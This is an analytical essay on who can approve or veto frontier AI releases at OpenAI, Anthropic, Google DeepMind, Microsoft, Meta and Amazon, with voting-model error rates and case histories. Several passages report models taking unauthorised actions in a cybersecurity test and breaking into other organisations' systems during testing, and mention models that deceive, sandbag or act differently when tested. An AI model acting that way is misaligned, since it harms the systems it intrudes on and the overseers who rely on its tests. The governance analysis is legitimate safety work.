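The SSC has the formal power that the SAG lacks, but it depends more on other people's evidence. According to The Decoder, senior management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and its part-time members have no publicly known dedicated staff. If two reviewers must both approve a model, and each is right 80% of the time on independent evidence, they let through 4% of unsafe models. If leadership and the SSC both relied on one report, as accurate as the shared report in the earlier example, they would approve about 9% of unsafe models. The SSC can require more reports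 from leadership, but reports based on the same tests would do little to close that gap.

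## Who can block a release at other AI companies

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release against the advice of the company's staff panel. Anthropic gives one member of staff a stronger position. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the key safety document goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, for approval. If both must agree, either can veto the document.

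The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic changes it often. The version history from Anthropic (2026) shows a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, two revisions in April, one in May, and version 3.4 on 8 July. The 2024 version already gave the same two officers the final decision on whether a new model was far enough below a capability threshold.

### How Anthropic approves a release

Anthropic's key document is its Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts write it, colleagues look for weak points, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

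In ordinary cases, Anthropic's officers make the decision first, then share it, the report and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the board. The policy gives neither body a specific power to reverse the decision, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework gives that power to its board. Anthropic's directors could still use their general authority over management. The Trust could also replace directors, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch.

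Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models already on the market and some that only staff use. A new model can come out between reports. If it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate, shorter analysis, but the policy sets out no approval procedure for these analyses.

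The RSO's claim to a veto over a release of this kind comes from the job's list of duties, which includes "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". The policy does not define "relevant", but the RSO makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and so has a good argument for deciding which releases need approval.

The mutual veto matters mainly because it lets the RSO stop a launch, which a chief executive can normally do without a special rule. The policy also gives the RSO's veto some protection. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If a proposal needs both officers, the RSO can block an attempt to abolish the veto. But the policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO, and a chief executive who could do both could replace an RSO who opposed a launch without changing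 the policy.

### When the two officers disagree

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers. The natural reading is that a release needs both approvals, so a deadlock blocks it. A different result would require an explicit rule, such as one that lets the board decide.

That reading works for a new model, but a Risk Report also covers models that customers are already using. If one officer refuses to approve the report, nothing in the policy takes those models off the market, so an officer who wants to withdraw one presumably has to persuade the other. Requiring both officers to agree would then favour caution before a launch and continued sale after it.

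In the voting model, two officers can vote in four ways, and a release goes ahead only if both vote yes. Each officer can stop every release, so their power to prevent is 1. Their power to initiate is 1/3, because an officer who switches to yes reverses only one of the three refusals. Each officer's vote is decisive when the other votes yes, which happens half the time, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 0.5. The veto holder on the panel of five has a higher measure, about 0.69, because under coin-toss voting at least two of four colleagues vote yes more often than one particular colleague does.

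The missing rule would matter whenever the two officers disagree. If each judges 80% of systems correctly and they use separate evidence, they disagree on 32% of systems. If both rely on one report of the kind described earlier, which points to the right decision for 90% of systems, they disagree on 22%. The table shows how four possible rules would handle those disagreements, assuming separate evidence and a board that is also right 80% of the time.

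| If the two officers disagree | Chief executive decisive | RSO decisive | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays unreleased | Half the time | Half the time | 4% | 36% |
| The scheduled launch goes ahead | Half the time | Half the time | 36% | 4% |
| The chief executive's view prevails | Always | Never | 20% | 20% |
| The board decides | Half the time | Half the time | 10.4% | 10.4% |

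When two equally good reviewers disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the system is as likely to be unsafe as it was before either of them looked. If 10% of proposed systems are unsafe, blocking a disputed release is better than letting the chief executive decide when a mistaken approval is more than nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The senior reviewer's veto on the panel of five was justified only above a ratio of about 68. A veto is much easier to justify against a single decider because the person using it disagrees with one person instead of three or four.

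Sending disputes to the board would be better still at moderate stakes. If 10% of systems are unsafe, an automatic refusal is better than a board decision only when a mistaken approval is more than 36 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. This calculation favors the board because it assumes that the directors have their own evidence, when in practice they would probably start from the same Risk Report. A shared report also makes the RSO's and the SSC's vetoes less useful.

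Anthropic has a deadlock rule for a different kind of vote, on shareholder questions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes one special share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow the split among the public's votes.

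If the founders deadlock, the public shareholders effectively have the casting vote; otherwise, they can't change the result. This will seldom happen, because seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, so someone would first have to abstain, be absent or leave. Two officers deadlock whenever they disagree, and the company has published no rule for resolving that.

### When the board and the Trust must agree too

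Anthropic's policy requires four approvals instead of two when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, the company concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high level of risk, but argues that its own models add little because competitors' models would pose the danger anyway. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report as well.

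Four people or bodies then hold vetoes, and only 1 of the 16 voting patterns ends in approval. Each one's vote changes the outcome in only 1 of the 8 ways the other three can vote, when all three approve. The extra approvals protect the public less than one might expect from these figures, because all four would read the same report. Under the shared-report assumptions used above, moving from two approvals to four cuts mistaken approvals from 9.1% to 5.9% and raises mistaken refusals from 31% to 47%. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the change is worthwhile only when a mistaken approval is at least 46 times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

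A better argument for involving the board and the Trust is that a marginal risk analysis is only partly about facts. Two people can agree on how dangerous a model and its rivals are, and still disagree on whether the rivals' behaviour excuses releasing it. The error rates above are not relevant to that disagreement. The two officers run or help to run a company that competes with those rivals, so it makes sense to ask trustees without a financial stake.

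The trigger is the weak point because the policy gives no test for when a marginal risk analysis plays a "major role", and the RSO interprets the policy. Officers who expect the Trust to object could justify the release on other grounds, such as the strength of the safeguards. They would again have the agenda-setter's advantage, this time because their choice of argument would determine who votes. However, at least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, and the board and the Trust see it afterwards, so many well-informed readers could notice a disguised argument.

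The Trust could also split two against two, since Lichtenberg found four of its five seats filled in October 2026. The trustees are Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The scaling policy does not specify how the Trust votes, but it requires the Trust's explicit approval, so a tie would presumably stop the report.

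In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right on both points, the Trust might hesitate to block a release on technical grounds, and it would have to consider whether the founders and employees would overrule its decision.

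The policy uses the opposite voting rule to decide when outsiders must examine a Risk Report. An outside review is compulsory if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that too much is missing, whereas approval under the four-veto rule requires all four to agree. The Trust can also ask for an outside review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

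Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days and hopes eventually to have their findings before the board and the Trust consider the report. The reviewers' main effect on the vote would then be to give both bodies the separate evidence they currently lack.

### Google DeepMind's launch forum

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit, a group called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases" (Google, 2026). Other forums review the many applications that Google builds on its models. A separate AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google describes the council as a complement to the launch forums, which does not imply that it can reverse their decisions.

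Google DeepMind sets out its policy on severe risks in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The current version, 3.1, dated 17 April, added a section on governance. According to the website ConductAtlas, the framework requires a suitable corporate governance body to approve the safety case for a model with critical capabilities before the model becomes generally available. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

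If this summary is accurate, the governance body can block a general release simply by not approving it, as Anthropic's two officers can. But the requirement covers only general availability, so the company may be free to offer a model to selected customers without that approval. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to limited access in September 2026, though the forum, senior management or the team that built the model could have made that decision.

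How much protection a council provides depends heavily on how it reaches agreement. Many committees work by consensus instead of formal votes, so a proposal passes unless somebody objects. This gives every member a veto in principle, but members have to speak up to use it, and people with doubts often stay quiet when their colleagues seem happy with the proposal.

Suppose a forum of five decides by consensus, so one objection blocks a release. Each member is right 80% of the time, and a member with doubts voices them only half the time. The forum would let through 7.8% of unsafe systems, because all five members would miss the danger or keep quiet about it, and a mistaken objection would block 41% of safe systems. A simple majority vote would do better, letting through 5.8% of unsafe systems and blocking 5.8% of safe ones. Consensus lets through very few unsafe systems only when members reliably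 say what they think.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Under Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates decide whether to release a model. This framework is separate from the board on which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reviewed models. If one executive handles each release, the arrangement is the simplest kind, in which a single person decides after receiving advice. If several executives decide together, the result depends on whether all of them must approve or one approval is enough.

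A delegate has formal authority to block a release only while the executive leaves the decision with them. The delegate's position is therefore weaker than that of Anthropic's RSO, whose responsibility for approving releases is written into the policy.

Meta's 2025 policy gives the release decision to a leadership team. Product or research teams, and where necessary reviewers from several fields, first examine the risk that remains after safeguards. The leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. In the bargaining model, the power to impose conditions as well as refuse is worth much more than a veto alone to anyone with moderate views.

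Amazon's 2025 policy also leaves the decision to senior leadership. If a model crosses a critical capability threshold, the evaluators report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards when deciding whether to launch. The report gives the chief security officer the information needed to object, but it does not confer a veto.

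xAI's 2025 framework took a different approach and planned to name an owner for each major area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a system. An owner is answerable for reducing a risk. Whether the owner can also hold back a product is a separate question, and the two can easily come apart: an employee may be responsible for preventing cyberattacks and still have to watch the company release a model that makes them easier.

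These four policies date from 2025, so they are a weaker guide to a release in late 2026 than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. METR's December 2025 comparison lists all four alongside Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which those two companies have since replaced.

### The rules side by side

| Company and policy | Who decides | Who else has a role | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
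| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate | SAG advises; SSC can halt a release | One executive decides on advice, and a board committee can block |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Trust learn of the decision, or must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role | Mutual veto, with no published rule for a disagreement |
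| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Launch Review forum | AGI Futures Council complements the launch forums | Council |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff recommend; internal audit and the board oversee | Executive decision on advice |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | A leadership team | Research, product and specialist reviewers advise | Leadership group that can impose conditions |
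| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) | Senior leadership | Evaluators report to the model team's senior vice president, the chief security officer and lawyers | Leadership group |

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of a release needing approval from an employee other than the chief executive. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has comparable power. A council such as Google's could give its members the same power, but only if the chief executive cannot overrule it. At Meta and Amazon, "leadership" decides, so everyone with a vote may report to someone who wants the launch.

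A mutual veto and a later block by a board committee are equivalent in the voting model, since a release needs both parties to accept it. They differ when one party does nothing. A busy RSO who has not approved a model holds it up. A board committee that can only object has to notice the problem, meet and act before the launch, or the model is released. OpenAI's SSC may work more like the RSO in practice, although its published power is to halt releases.

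A determined chief executive at Anthropic could still override the RSO's veto, but launching a model without the RSO's approval would, on the natural reading, break the company's policy. By contrast, an OpenAI chief executive who rejects the SAG's advice is following that company's framework. Anthropic staff could report the breach anonymously, and if the company substantiated the report and found a material safety risk, it would have to notify the board promptly. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

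### Who ordered Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its own work at least twice in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan attributes the pause to the company, not to any officer.

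Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model, though no such incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. In the same month Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

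Amodei announced the training delay, but it is not public who made the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the chief executive's essay that begins "We recently decided" and does not mention the RSO, the board or the Trust. The scaling policy gives the chief executive and the RSO the final say on development plans, so both probably took part. But under a mutual veto, a delay is the only outcome either officer can impose alone, so Amodei may have insisted on it, the RSO may have refused to go ahead, or they may have agreed from the start.

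The policy probably did not require the delay. A revision in April 2026 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, even if no rule requires it, and Amodei described this delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. As recently as October, Mowshowitz had read the share filing as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay shows that the company's leaders were willing to slow down on their own, but it is poor evidence about the RSO's veto, which would be tested only if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

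In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. "Anthropic" could mean the chief executive, the two officers, the board or the Trust, and they might reach that belief at different times. Under a mutual veto, the more worried officer would decide whether to stop new models, provided the other respected the rule.

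It is also unclear how much Anthropic lost by delaying training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that pausing pretraining for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If so, the delay did little harm even if the refusal was mistaken, but it also did little to postpone those capabilities.

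In the same essay, Lifland expects more from a measure that sounds smaller. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland projects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

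The waiting period works without a veto, because the model stays out of that research for two weeks unless somebody changes the rule. OpenAI has built a similar default into its monitoring. According to Nolan, new tools alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and the activity pauses automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. A disagreement within those teams would therefore end in a pause. Anthropic's policy implies, but does not state, that a release would also pause if its two officers disagreed about it.

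## Which systems reach the panel and what allows a block

The voting models cover only what happens after a system reaches the panel. Somebody first has to decide whether the system needs a review, and a senior reviewer with a veto cannot block a system that nobody submits.

Suppose one employee screens new systems, sends those that look dangerous to the panel of five, and lets the rest be deployed. The employee and each reviewer are right 80% of the time, and each has independent evidence.

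| Which systems the panel sees | Panel's voting rule | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Simple majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All of them | Senior reviewer has a veto | 3.6% | 22.2% |
| Only those the employee flags | Simple majority | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| Only those the employee flags | Senior reviewer has a veto | 22.9% | 4.4% |

When an employee decides which systems go to the panel, the process becomes what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, because a system is released if either the employee or the panel thinks it is safe. Adding a veto to this process lowers mistaken approvals by less than two percentage points, while sending every system to the panel lowers them by about 19. No company can convene a full panel for every small change, so the employee still has to sort systems but should refer anything doubtful. If the employee refers 95% of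 unsafe systems and half of the safe ones, a panel with a veto releases 8.4% of unsafe systems and blocks 11.1% of safe ones.

### What counts as covered

In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it assesses before a release and left it to the terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. Even if that is right, a reviewer who now finds a model dangerously persuasive has no threshold to cite.

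Policies also differ on when a model must be reviewed. METR compared company policies and found that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after it. An evaluation does not always lead to a panel decision, however. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models that only staff use. The company's newer Frontier Governance Framework largely applies to models that outsiders use, according to Not For Private Gain.

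It is harder to define which updates need review. Suppose a company must review any new version that is at least 25% more capable than the one before it, on some agreed scale, and it releases five updates that each add 10%. None of the updates needs a review, yet the fifth version is 61% more capable than the original. If the rule instead compares each version with the last one the panel reviewed, the third update triggers a review, at 33%. Anthropic's policy makes this second comparison but leaves the size of the increase to judgment.

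Any rule for which systems need review leaves doubtful cases, and whoever decides them has some control over what the panel reviews. OpenAI sends these cases to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and Anthropic sends them to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Both arrangements are safer than letting the product team decide, because a team that expects a refusal has a reason to call its new model an update to avoid review.

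### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review panel, the Deployment Safety Board, in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described it in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff from both companies gave the board documents on the risks they had found and the tests they had run. By October 2023, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own later review of each product, because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks.

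By then, GPT-4 had reached members of the public without the board's approval. Microsoft tested it in India through Bing in 2022, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

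It is unclear why Microsoft's staff did not wait for the board. They may not have thought of the test as a deployment. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. If GPT-4 replaced one of those models, the change might have looked like an update to an existing experiment. But the thresholds applied to the model, whatever product it ran in, and people outside the two companies were using it, so the test looks like a first release under the rule as Microsoft later described it.

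The test also exposed a weakness that no voting rule could have fixed, because Microsoft had both the model and the search engine and could go ahead without anyone's cooperation.

OpenAI's directors did not fully know what the safety board was approving. According to Madhyamam, Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about the Indian test informally after a board meeting in which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

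Those enhancements are relevant to the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. If individual enhancements went to the safety board in 2022, it is hard to argue that a new version of the whole model was too minor to go to the board a year later.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about such an argument in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to court coverage quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz.

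These reports do not name the model, and they describe the panel as OpenAI's own. But the local newspaper Piedmont Exedra reported a matching allegation about GPT-4 Turbo from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. In answer to a hypothetical question, David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct. He offered no view on whether the allegation was true.

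*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman told the court he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest. This general denial does not explain what he understood the lawyers to have decided. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a nonprofit, so the verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's approval.

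Murati's sworn account is good evidence of a dispute over coverage, but weaker evidence of Altman's intentions, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers. Either way, the question of whether the panel had to review the model went to the legal department. If doubtful cases had gone to the panel, Altman's account of the legal advice would have mattered much less.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the two-part trigger

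A model can go through the whole review without being subject to a safeguard because someone judges that the condition for that safeguard has not been met. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented the protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

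OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule, and that the extra protections were required only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

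OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This is the stronger complaint, because it holds even if OpenAI's reading was right. A company that interprets its own rule while preparing a launch has an interest in the narrower reading. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California law.

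The choice between the two readings affects how many dangerous models get the protections. Suppose a model has both abilities, and the test for each detects it 80% of the time. A rule that requires only a positive cyber test applies to 80% of such models. A rule that requires positive results on both tests applies to only 64%, if the tests miss independently.

The dispute over the evidence was harder to resolve. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. With such evidence, the treatment of inconclusive results matters a great deal. Suppose tests show a dangerous ability in 20% of models, rule it out in 50% and leave the other 30% uncertain. A rule would cover 20% of models if it applied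 only once tests had demonstrated the ability, and 50% if it applied until tests had ruled the ability out.

OpenAI used the first approach for GPT-5.3-Codex, which "did not demonstrate" autonomy. Six months later, it used the second for GPT-6 Astra, tightening security because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The second approach is more cautious, and OpenAI could have made it the written rule for every threshold.

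The case also suggests that the SAG's score of zero in the voting model understates its influence, because an adviser who judges whether a safeguard's trigger has been met can decide whether the safeguard is discussed at all. The SAG had no vote on the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but its judgment about autonomy helped to establish that the model did not need the disputed protections.

### Harm before a release decision

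In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while the models were still being tested. No release had been proposed, so a panel's veto over releases could not have prevented the harm.

People at OpenAI twice chose to continue the tests. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming its cyber tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems after being left in environments that did not isolate them, so the gap is not limited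 to one company's rules.

The SSC's powers might already extend to tests, but OpenAI has not explained publicly which "safety and security" actions need the committee's approval. The committee could have refused to let a risky test resume only if those actions include such a decision, rather than just releases and the policies around them.

Reviewers rely on test results to judge how dangerous a model is, but somebody has to permit the tests before those results exist. Holding the panel's review earlier would therefore not solve the problem by itself. A company could instead have reviewers approve the test conditions, such as how well the environment isolates the model, who monitors it and what event ends the test. In doing so, the reviewers would have to assume that the model might have the abilities it is being tested for.

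### Blocking on judgment or on a stated ground

The rules may give a reviewer a broad veto, which lets them block a system whenever they judge its release to be a bad idea, or a narrow veto, which requires a stated ground such as a missing test or a crossed threshold. The SSC's power is broad because it can halt a release even when the system is below the thresholds. Fortune (2024) described the committee as able to delay any launch until safety concerns had been addressed.

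On the panel of five, the broad veto blocked 22.2% of safe systems because the senior reviewer could stop a release on a mistaken hunch. Suppose instead that the senior reviewer keeps an ordinary vote but can veto only with proof that the system breaks a written rule. Assume the reviewer has proof half the time when they rightly think a system is unsafe, and has something that passes for proof one time in ten when they wrongly think a safe system is unsafe.

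| Senior reviewer's power | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote only | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Narrow veto | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Broad veto | 3.6% | 22.2% |

The narrow veto gives half the broad veto's protection while blocking a tenth as many safe systems. If 10% of proposed systems are unsafe, the narrow veto beats a simple majority once a mistaken approval is about 14 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The broad veto does so only at 68 times. The narrow veto also beats the rule requiring any four votes, up to a ratio of about 42. These results depend on the invented rates of proof. If proof of a real danger were available only one time in ten, the narrow veto would distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones no better than the broad veto does, and it would rarely stop anything.

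Proof is most likely to be missing when the danger is new. For example, a reviewer may have good reason to distrust a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, even if no one has written a rule against that behavior yet.

The stated ground for a block also affects what the product team proposes. In the agenda-setter model, where safeguards run from 0 to 10, a proposer who wanted 2 had to offer 4 to a reviewer who wanted 7. If the reviewer may block only proposals below 3, the proposer offers 3. Raising that limit to 5 raises the offer only to 4, because the reviewer would still accept 4 rather than have no release. The proposer offers 5 only if the rule requires the reviewer to block anything lower. A duty to block can therefore lead to stronger safeguards than a right to block.

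### An AI reviewer with broad or narrow authority

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compares broad and narrow authority in an experiment where one AI model proposed one of seven options and a second model reviewed the proposal. The best option was the one that produced the most overall benefit without breaking a fixed rule. Under the broad power, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision. Under the narrow power, the reviewer could replace a proposal only by correctly documenting that it broke the rule and that the replacement did not. Ali applied both powers to the same review, so any difference in the result came from the authority alone.

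The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In the spatial tasks, they had to choose a policy for seven imaginary people with different preferred positions, and the rule barred any policy too far from one protected person's position. In the portfolio tasks, they had to choose public projects that fit a budget and reached enough of a protected group. For each type of task, Ali supplied 96 correct proposals, 96 that broke the rule, and 96 that obeyed it but were not the best available.

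| What the broad power did | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks: spoiled a correct proposal | 85 of 96 | 85 of 96 |
| Spatial tasks: turned an inferior proposal into the best one | 2 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Portfolio tasks: spoiled a correct proposal | 57 of 96 | 39 of 96 |
| Portfolio tasks: turned an inferior proposal into the best one | 49 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

The narrow power would score zero in every row by definition, because it does not let the reviewer act on a proposal that obeys the rule. In the experiment, this restriction prevented a great deal of damage on spatial tasks and sacrificed few improvements, but it sacrificed many on portfolio tasks. When a proposal broke the rule, the two powers produced the best option almost equally often.

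Which power is better therefore depends on the quality of the proposals. Among portfolio proposals that obey the rule, the narrow power is better for Qwen if more than 46% are already correct, and for Mistral if more than 68% are. A company whose product teams usually submit sound proposals has more to lose from a reviewer with broad authority.

In a second test, Ali explicitly gave the reviewers the choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the question. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of 48 rule-breaking ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, and three of its replacements broke the rule. Neither model escalated any cases, so a reviewer evidently will not always use a milder option when offered one.

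The experiment is weak evidence of how often a human panel would spoil good decisions, because it had no human reviewers and used synthetic tasks, each with a known right answer. The broad power also went further than a veto, because the reviewer could impose its own choice, whereas a senior reviewer who blocks a release only brings about the default. Ali's distinction between checkable and discretionary questions is more applicable to human panels. Reviewers can check from a record whether a required test took place or whether security met the written standard, but they have no such record for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ali suggests, but did not test, letting a reviewer act alone on verifiable violations and send other objections to a further vote. On a release panel, the senior reviewer would then have a veto only over verifiable violations, and everything else would go to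 an ordinary vote.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Sahoo and colleagues propose review committees for military uses of AI. The committees could halt the transfer or deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. They could do so only when a case met a predefined threshold, such as credible military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or violations of international law. The proposal includes protection against retaliation and gives people from the affected communities votes equal to those of technical experts.

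Fixing the triggers in advance makes the veto harder to use for unrelated ends and lets the proposer know what to avoid. But "credible" military integration needs as much interpretation as long-range autonomy did, so the proposal still needs someone to rule on doubtful cases.

To show why ethics reviews fail without a veto, the paper includes a small mathematical model. Responsibility spreads across a chain of *n* organisations, each of which coordinates with the others with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

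ρ = α^(n − 1) / n

With the paper's default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, only about 13% is enforceable. Competition also weakens restraint, which settles at 0.15 for each organisation on a scale from 0 to 1 under the default settings, because an organisation that holds back loses funding to its rivals.

The model represents a veto by setting ρ to 1 and restraint to whatever level the modeller chooses to enforce. The jump from 13% to 100% is therefore an assumption, so the model is not evidence that a veto would work. It leaves out deployments that never reach the committee, disputes over whether a trigger applies, and organisations that go ahead anyway, as Microsoft did with its test in India. If one deployment in five escaped the committee, ρ would be at most 0.8, still far above 13%. The case for a veto could therefore survive a more realistic assumption, but finding the true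 figure requires studying real veto decisions, which Sahoo and colleagues list as future work.

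## What gives a veto weight: information, appointments and outside enforcement

A written veto can stop a release only if its holder knows which releases to stop and the company obeys. The holder also has to keep the job after using the veto. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A person with formal authority often lacks real authority when they know less than the person asking for approval.

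### Approving what one cannot check

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has formal authority over an agent who looks for a project. The principal could be a board committee, and the agent the staff who prepare a release. Some of the several possible release plans are bad, and at first nobody knows which ones. The committee learns the truth with probability *E* and the staff with probability *e*. An informed committee picks the plan it likes best. If only the staff are informed, they recommend their own favourite and the committee accepts it, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, no plan goes ahead.

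The committee's expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of studying the plans

where *B* is the value of its favourite plan and α is the share of that value it can expect from the staff's favourite. In the simplest version, α is the chance that both sides prefer the same plan, and a plan that only the staff prefer is worth nothing to the committee.

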